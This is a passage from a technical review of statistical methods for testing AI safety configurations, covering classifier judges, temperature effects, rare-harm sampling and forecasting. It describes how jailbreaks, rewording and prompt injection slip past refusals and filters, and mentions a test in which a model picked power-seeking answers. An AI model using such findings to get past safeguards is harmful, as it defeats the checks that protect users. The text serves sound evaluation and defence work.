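The names of the filter modes are misleading, because the strict filter blocks less than the mild one. The mild filter replaces a response with a standard refusal if the classifier's estimated probability of harm is 0.5 or more, while the strict filter does so only at 0.8 or more. This is consistent with the strict filter's higher rates in all three columns of the filter table.

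A more serious problem is that the same classifier also judges the final responses. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the measurements therefore share any blind spots. The effect may be worse with the mild filter, which has already replaced every response that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal. Abdulkadir gives no separate threshold for the judge, but if it is also 0.5, the usual choice for a two-way classifier, the judge can label only the refusals themselves as harmful.

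This is possible because the classifier reads the prompt and the response together, so an alarming prompt can lead it to flag a polite refusal. Such false alarms would also explain why the jailbreak rate with the mild filter is exactly 90% for 14 of the 16 system prompts and 88% for the other two, since the classifier would mostly be reacting to the same 50 prompts followed by the same refusal. On this interpretation, the 43.5% malware rate consists entirely of false alarms, and the difference between the filters mostly reflects how the classifier treats refusals.

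The rate for harmless requests has a related flaw. Without a filter, the classifier flagged 39% of the responses to those requests, so the mild filter probably replaced about that many with refusals. The measured rate still improved to 23% because the classifier did not flag some of the refusals. None of the study's measures records whether a harmless request got an answer, so a search based on them can favor a configuration that refuses many harmless requests.

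A developer can check for this problem before using any of the evaluation budget by pairing the standard refusal with every test prompt and running the judge on the pairs. If the judge flags more than a few pairs, the developer needs a different judge or should count every standard refusal as safe without running the judge on it.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

Abdulkadir fixed the temperature at 0.3, or 0.2 for purely code prompts. Other studies have varied it, with conflicting results on whether a higher temperature makes a model more harmful.

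Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. A language-model judge labeled each response a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose label changed from one seed to another rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

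The rate of full compliance, however, was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at that temperature may be less coherent and so fail to help with the request. On these requests, which contained no jailbreak, a higher temperature made responses less predictable but didn't make full compliance more common.

The instability also varied by subject. Larsen classified 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material as unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with many borderline requests will therefore make every configuration look less stable.

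Some of the changes came from the judge. Even at temperature 0, small differences in floating-point arithmetic can change a response, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses with all five seeds for only 154 prompts (18%). The judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those prompts. The choice of judge mattered more. On the same 35,005 responses from two of the models, one judge labeled 5.6% as full compliance and another labeled 8.3%.

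Larsen recommends testing each prompt several times at higher temperatures, because at temperature 1 a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five responses for only 90.3% of prompts. This is good advice for deciding how a model treats a particular prompt, but not for estimating a configuration's average harm rate. Suppose a developer runs m prompts r times each. The variance of the average is

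(B + W/r)/m,

where B is the variance of the harm rate between prompts and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. For a fixed total of mr tests, this is smallest when r = 1. The developer should therefore use new prompts for as long as they last, and repeat old ones only after that.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested higher temperatures, up to 2, on seven models with 2,650 prompts and ten seeds. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, and checked whether the model still refused them when sampling. At temperature 2, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. For 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent response that didn't refuse.

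These figures show that refusals become less reliable, but they don't measure how much the harm rate rises. A score measured only on prompts that were refused under greedy decoding can only stay the same or fall. If sampling answers 81 of 1,000 prompts that greedy decoding refused, but refuses 81 that greedy decoding answered, the overall refusal rate doesn't change. About half of the 2,650 prompts were harmless requests that a model should answer, so refusing fewer of them is an improvement. In a separate analysis of prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

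They also propose a remedy, which a developer could test as another setting. The model first generates a few words greedily. If they match the opening of a known refusal, the model completes that refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples as usual. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added only 2–4% to the median response time for other prompts.

Studies of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, found clearer harm from high temperatures. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. But that score, Safe@K, counts a prompt as safe only if all K responses to it are safe, so it can fall even when the average harm rate stays the same. For example, a model that always responds safely to 60% of prompts and never to the rest scores 60% for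 any K. If a higher temperature gave every response to every prompt a 60% chance of being safe, the average harm rate would not change, but the score for K = 5 would fall to about 8%.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measured attack success rates for two models trained with its method to decide whether a request was safe before reasoning about it. The rates generally rose with temperature, and on a set of difficult jailbreaks they rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Raising top-p and top-k, which control how many less likely words the model can choose from, also tended to increase the rates, but by less. *SafeChain* found no significant effect of top-p or top-k.

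The studies used different models, prompts, temperature ranges and definitions of safety, so they don't establish a general rule. Larsen used plain requests and so might also have missed an effect that appears under attack. A developer should therefore test at the temperature it will deploy or, if it hasn't chosen one, include two or three temperatures in a factorial design.

The same applies to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* explains that the company runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, because that covers the vast majority of usage, and its capability evaluations at the highest. This is a sensible use of a limited testing budget, but the safety results may not hold for users who choose a higher setting.

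### Comparisons by the large developers

The largest developers have compared safeguards around their own models, but they publish results for a few settings rather than dozens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two configurations of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

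Anthropic's system cards, which report a model's safety tests, also compare results with and without a system prompt. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared its chat service, claude.ai, with the developer API without a system prompt. It found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single requests and in longer conversations. Anthropic reports a similar improvement for Claude Mythos 5.1, which without those instructions gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says it largely dealt with certain safety problems, some of them in child safety, by changing the system prompt, and that it plans to address them in training for later models.

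These results suggest that system prompts can have a larger effect than Abdulkadir's malware passages did. This isn't surprising, since the models were much more capable and the company that trained them wrote the instructions.

In *path to astra*, OpenAI describes combining refusals learned in training with classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this result compares two models, a developer can't use it to choose which safeguards to put around either one.

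The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside group SecureBio, provides a clearer comparison. It describes tests of one model checkpoint with different biological safeguards. One variant had its classifiers switched off but kept the model's own refusals, another had neither, and others had full production safeguards. On a benchmark of requests for help evading biological screening, an early variant without classifiers rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout.

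If SecureBio had tested only the complete configurations, it would have seen a perfect record before and after the repair, because the classifiers masked the failure of the model's own refusals. No one would have known that users depended on a single layer of protection. The three kinds of variant are three of the four combinations in a factorial design with two safeguards. The missing combination, classifiers without the model's own refusals, would show how well the classifiers work alone.

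Testing layers separately can save many tests. Suppose the model produces a harmful response to 2% of attacks and the classifiers miss 2% of harmful responses. If the two failures are independent, a harmful response gets through in 0.04% of attacks. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 7,500 tests of the complete system to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A thousand tests of each layer would estimate its 2% failure rate with a standard error of about 0.4 points. But the failures may not be independent, because a request worded so obscurely that the model doesn't recognize it as harmful may confuse the classifiers too. Multiplying the two rates would then make the system look safer than it is, so the developer still has to spend some of the budget testing the complete configuration.

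In these statements, no company reports how many system prompts or filter thresholds it tried before choosing the released version, or how it divided its tests among them. Without this information, outsiders can't judge how much of the released version's apparent safety came from picking the luckiest of many candidates. They also can't tell whether any of these companies uses the allocation methods described earlier.

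### Testers learn and configurations change

Red-teamers improve with practice, so their results depend on when they test each configuration. Suppose two configurations are equally safe, and testers make 500 attempts on one and then 500 on the other. If their chance of success rises steadily from 2% to 6% over the 1,000 attempts, they will succeed in about 3% of attempts on the first and 5% on the second, making the second look less safe. More attempts make this false difference more convincing, since with ten times as many and the same rise in success rate, it would be about five standard errors.

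Switching between the configurations in short, randomly ordered blocks removes most of this bias. It also helps if the testers don't know which configuration they are attacking, since they may try harder on the one they expect to fail.

A developer could instead collect a fixed set of attacks and run it on every configuration. This makes the order irrelevant, but if testers wrote the attacks against the current configuration and kept those that worked, any replacement will tend to look safer, even if it is just as vulnerable to attacks written for it. OpenAI says it first tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that test rankings learned earlier can become unreliable once a new defense is in place.

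Attempts that build on each other, like related prompts, provide less information than independent ones. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, gives one of the few published figures for effort per test. The test used prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while coding. Attackers who adapted their methods made 200 attempts per scenario. Their success rate was 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

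The precision of an average success rate depends more on the number of scenarios than on the number of attempts. For illustration, if results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, 200 attempts at that scenario give about as much information as ten independent ones. Once a scenario has had a few dozen attempts, a developer comparing average success rates would usually learn more from a new scenario than from further attempts at the same one.

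A configuration may also change over time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On July 1, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model had a new classifier that blocked a known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August 7 Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Harm and refusal rates measured in June might therefore no longer have applied by August, even though the model's name had not changed.

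Changes during testing cause the same problem on a smaller scale. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. An average of the results from before and after such an update would describe a configuration that nobody will deploy. The developer should treat the updated version as a new candidate with no test results yet.

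New results for the updated version may not be comparable with old results for the others, because the testers, the judge or the provider's model may have changed in the meantime. Starting again would use much of the budget, so a developer can first check for such changes by rerunning one old configuration alongside the new one, with the same prompts in the same week. If the old configuration's harm rate has changed by more than chance would explain, the earlier results for the other configurations are probably out of date too.

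## What repeated sampling shows about rare harmful outputs

Most safety tests run each prompt once or a few times, so a prompt that produces a harmful response once in 1,000 tries nearly always passes. Three studies ran the same prompts many times to find such responses. None was designed to choose among configurations of one model, but their results suggest how a developer could use repeated sampling to do so, and where it would waste tests.

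### Ten thousand responses to every request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and contained no jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

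| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had responded harmfully to more.

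A reversal like this doesn't require any change in the average harm rate. Suppose configuration A always responds harmfully to 1% of requests and never to the rest, while configuration B has a 0.1% chance of responding harmfully each time it answers any request. A's average harm rate is ten times B's. But after about ten responses per request, B has responded harmfully at least once to about as many requests as A, and after 10,000 it has done so for nearly all of them, while A is still at 1%.

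Which of the two is safer depends on how many times people repeat a request. If users ask once, B does a tenth as much harm. If an attacker can send the same request thousands of times, B will eventually answer almost anything, while A will keep refusing 99% of requests. Before choosing what to measure, the developer therefore has to estimate how many times a realistic attacker would retry.

Sampling this deeply is also expensive. Each model produced 3.13 million responses, so doing the same for 48 configurations would take about 150 million.

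### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference. If the altered version gives k responses x₁, …, x_k to a request, the estimated probability of harm under the original model is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, p is the probability that the original model gives that exact response, and q is the probability that the altered version does. A harmful response that the altered version gives 2,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/2,000.

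Suppose the original model responds harmfully with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered version does so with probability 20%, with every harmful response made more likely by the same factor. Of 500 samples from the altered version, about 100 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million responses for the same precision, and 500 responses from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

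In practice, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, not 2,500 times fewer as in this example. For instance, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction was smaller because real altered versions make some harmful responses much more likely and others hardly more likely, which makes the weights uneven.

Very uneven weights can make the estimate from a single run badly wrong, even though the method is correct on average. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind of harmful response with probability 1 in 10,000, but the altered version gives it with probability 1 in 100,000. In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, that response never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 100 times the true value.

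Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against the 10,000 ordinary samples and found that most agreed. They left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harm, so the check doesn't cover the rarest cases. Their lowest estimate, for one request to Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to confirm with 10,000 samples.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) got poor results when they retested the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. For three categories of StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, their estimates, each averaged over five runs of 1,024 samples, were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. In the first two categories, the altered version of the model produced harmful responses less often than the original, so it couldn't have helped. The poor results may reflect a weak reimplementation more than a flaw in the method.

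Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no altered version. It pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial responses that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the responses' weights to compensate. Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method showed a clear advantage at these fairly high harm rates.

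Their comparison also shows why a developer should define harm before sampling. When they lowered the toxicity threshold on a story-writing task after collecting the samples, the error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because the altered version had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The error of Liu and colleagues' method stayed below 15%.

### Sharing samples among configurations

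Even at 500 samples per request, testing 313 requests on 48 configurations would take 7.5 million responses. A developer might avoid generating most of these by using the same samples for every configuration, although Angell and colleagues didn't try this.

The developer would draw 500 responses to each request from one altered model and have the judge label each response once. A different system prompt or temperature changes p, the probability of each response, but the developer can calculate the new value without generating more responses. For an output filter, the developer would count any harmful response it blocks as safe. About 156,500 judged responses would give estimates for all 48 configurations. Because all the estimates would come from the same responses, some of the sampling error would cancel in comparisons between them.

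If the altered model rarely gives the harmful responses typical of a configuration, the estimates for that configuration would be poor. The developer also needs both the model's weights, to make the altered version, and the probability of every word in each response. A company that uses another company's model through an API usually has neither.

### The same request in other words

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

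Angell and colleagues confirmed the effect with ordinary sampling, drawing 100 responses to each of 100 requests from three models. With the original wording, between 5% and 17% of the requests produced at least one harmful response, depending on the model. With the rewording that had the highest estimate, between 31% and 64% did.

A very precise estimate for one wording is weak evidence of how a configuration handles the request in general. The developer would usually learn more from testing several wordings with fewer samples each.

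### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Users will also send prompts that no test set contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a small test set to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be among many more prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that estimate the probability of a rare output directly.

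Jones and colleagues begin with each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single response to it shows the harmful behavior. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a line like this for many kinds of data. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, even when n is far larger than the test set.

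Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. On a straight line through these two points, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 3/4, so it goes from −4 for 100 prompts to −3 for 1,000, −2.25 for 10,000 and −1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to draw a harmful response about 2% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the riskiest tested prompt had a probability of 0.16% instead of 0.1%, the forecast would double to about 4%.

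In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each substance instead of sampling responses. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. For the average to be that high, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment that sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was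 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

A later test on real user prompts was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured how likely models were to begin a response with an offensive word when given toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

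Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of prompts that turn out to be riskiest. If one kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 user prompts would contain about ten. If those prompts are unusually dangerous and the test set contains none, its ten highest scores won't reflect that danger.

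A developer could use the method to forecast how risky each configuration's riskiest prompt would be, then drop the configurations with the highest forecasts. But an average error of a factor of 50 is too large to distinguish configurations whose riskiest prompts differ by a factor of two. Running the same prompts on every configuration might make the errors similar across configurations and the forecasts easier to compare, but Jones and colleagues didn't test this.

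One of their experiments did vary the system prompt. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then forecast the highest probability with which any one prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned multiple-choice answer, such as one that increased its own power. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Forecasting the worst case could help a company whose customers write their own system prompts, but a developer choosing among 48 candidates is looking for the best one.

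### A direct test of allocation

Jones and colleagues also tested whether forecasts help decide where to spend a testing budget. In their example, a tester wants to find the prompt most likely to elicit a harmful response and can generate candidate prompts with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku. They assumed a Sonnet prompt costs 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku prompt. The tester first gets 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, then forecasts which model's prompts would include the riskier one if that model received the whole budget.

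Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking whichever model was more often the right choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

The gain of nine percentage points is modest, and the settings probably share many prompts, which makes it weaker evidence than 223 independent trials would be. If the same accuracy applied to pairs of configurations, the developer would choose the worse one more than a third of the time. The forecast would be most useful in an early round, for eliminating configurations that are worse by orders of magnitude.

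### Retesting prompts that passed

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) test every prompt a few times to decide which ones to test more. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, five times each on two models. In a separate run, they tested every prompt 150 times to see which failures the first run had missed. They call a prompt a hidden failure if it passed all five of the first tests but failed at least once in the second run.

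| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses, 5 tests per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 tests per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that passed all 5 tests | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The first two rows matter most for choosing a configuration by its average harm rate. The second run took 854,100 responses per model and barely changed the average, so nearly all of those responses were unnecessary for comparing averages. Sampling each prompt more times helps to find the individual prompts that can produce harmful responses, for instance to train a better filter. This is the active-search problem, with prompts in place of configurations.

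To reduce the testing needed to find those prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first run's results to predict a prompt's risk from its wording and embedding. They used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five tests, then examined the 10% with the highest predicted risk. For Qwen, 40.8% of these were hidden failures, 2.54 times the rate among all the prompts that had passed (95% confidence interval 2.30–2.81). For Gemma, 7.1% were hidden failures, 1.87 times the corresponding rate (1.34–2.36).

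For Qwen, retesting that 10% would take about 370 responses for each hidden failure found, compared with about 940 for prompts chosen at random. Stopping at a prompt's first failure would lower both figures. A simple rule that ranked prompts by their similarity to the five nearest failed prompts did almost as well as the classifier, with gains of 2.40 and 1.68.

About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore warn that a low predicted risk doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

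They also compared two configurations of Qwen, with and without a basic safety system prompt, on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. With 25 responses per prompt, the unsafe rate was 0.6% with the safety prompt and 6.2% without it. With only five responses per prompt, the rates were 0.6% and 5.9%. For a difference this large, about 160 tests of each configuration would have an 80% chance of giving a statistically significant result. There were too few hidden failures, 2 with the safety prompt and 21 without it, to show whether the ranking helped.

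Targeted retests could mislead a developer who used them to compare configurations. If two configurations each faced their own list of risky prompts, the one with the more accurate list would show more failures, even if both were equally safe. The developer should run every configuration on the combined list and estimate harm rates only from prompts chosen at random. Broadwater and Broadwater haven't shown that a ranking learned from one configuration works for another.

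### When false alarms outnumber real harms

All these methods depend on a judge, and the judge's mistakes matter more as harm becomes rarer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation

observed rate = F + (S − F) × true rate,

where F is the share of safe responses that the judge flags and S is the share of harmful responses that it catches.

Suppose a judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of safe ones. A configuration with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 then has an observed rate of 1.01%, and one with twice that harm rate has 1.02%. Only about 1 in 100 of the responses flagged for the safer configuration is actually harmful. Ranking the two correctly 95% of the time would take about 5.5 million tests on each with this judge, compared with 81,000 with a perfect one. The order can again reverse if the judge's false-alarm rate is higher for the safer configuration, here by just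 over 0.01 percentage points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the observed rate for the judge's errors and gives a confidence interval for the result. This works well for common harms, but it relies on a false-alarm rate that the developer has to estimate from human-labeled responses. With 1,000 safe responses, an estimate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is about 30 times the harm rate in the example.

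It is still practical to check every flagged response by hand, as in the final retest of a chosen configuration. In 100,000 tests of the safer configuration, people would read only about 1,010 responses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 automated evaluators at an educational AI company, also found that false alarms were the main problem once real failures became rare. It recommends a panel of judges that passes a response as soon as one judge passes it, so most responses need only one judge. If two judges each flagged 1% of safe responses independently, both would flag only 1 in 10,000. But both judges would probably make mistakes on the same responses, so the improvement would be smaller.

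Repeated sampling makes false alarms a bigger problem when a single flagged response makes a prompt count as a failure. If a judge flags 1 in 10,000 safe responses, a model that never gives a harmful response would appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 10,000 responses each. Angell and colleagues' judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on Olmo's responses, since only 17.9% of requests had any flagged response. If that rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 1 in 50,000. The figures for other models could include more false alarms, because each model words its refusals differently.

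In importance sampling, a single false alarm can dominate the estimate. In the earlier example, the altered version responds safely 80% of the time and the original model almost always does, so each safe response has a weight of about 1.25. Mistakenly flagging one as harmful adds 0.0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true probability of harm.

Broadwater and Broadwater's judge agreed with one author's labels on 80.0% of 200 responses. The author labeled 81.1% of the flagged responses as failures, and the judge caught 76.0% of the failures the author found. These figures imply that the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses the author considered safe, or 16%. That rate can't apply to the whole study, because Gemma's unsafe rate was only 0.63%. The sample contained a far higher share of flagged responses than the whole study, so it doesn't show the false-alarm rate that matters for hidden failures.

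Even if the judge wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 safe responses, 14% of safe prompts would appear to be hidden failures after 150 tests, not far below the 16.0% reported for Qwen. The judge may also wrongly flag responses to some kinds of prompts more often than others. The classifier, trained on the same judge's labels, would then rank those prompts as risky, and the retests would seem to confirm the ranking.

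### Users who adapt to the configuration

The studies draw their test prompts and simulated user prompts from the same sources, but attackers choose prompts after seeing how the deployed configuration responds. The results on rewording show how much this difference can matter, since an attacker who tries 25 wordings needs only one that works. The configuration that is safest on the original wordings may therefore not be the safest against that attacker.

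Users who adapt also break the forecast's assumption that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated this with a model that had to keep a password secret. When the test set contained only the mildest type of attack and the simulated users sent the other types, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two sets of prompts can have almost the same distribution of risk scores and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores.

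Even a correct forecast can underestimate the harm if attackers share what they find. In the earlier example, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts draws a harmful response 2% of the time. If users send it once in every 100,000 prompts, it produces about one harmful response per 5 million prompts. If someone publishes it and it becomes a tenth of all prompts, it produces one per 500. A developer who expects sharing should therefore give more weight to the riskiest prompt than to the average.

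Rankings like Broadwater and Broadwater's have a similar weakness, because they are designed to find prompts that resemble earlier failures. Attackers learn as human testers do, and they have a reason to try something different once the developer has blocked one kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. This would help the developer notice new attacks, but it couldn't help them choose a configuration before release.
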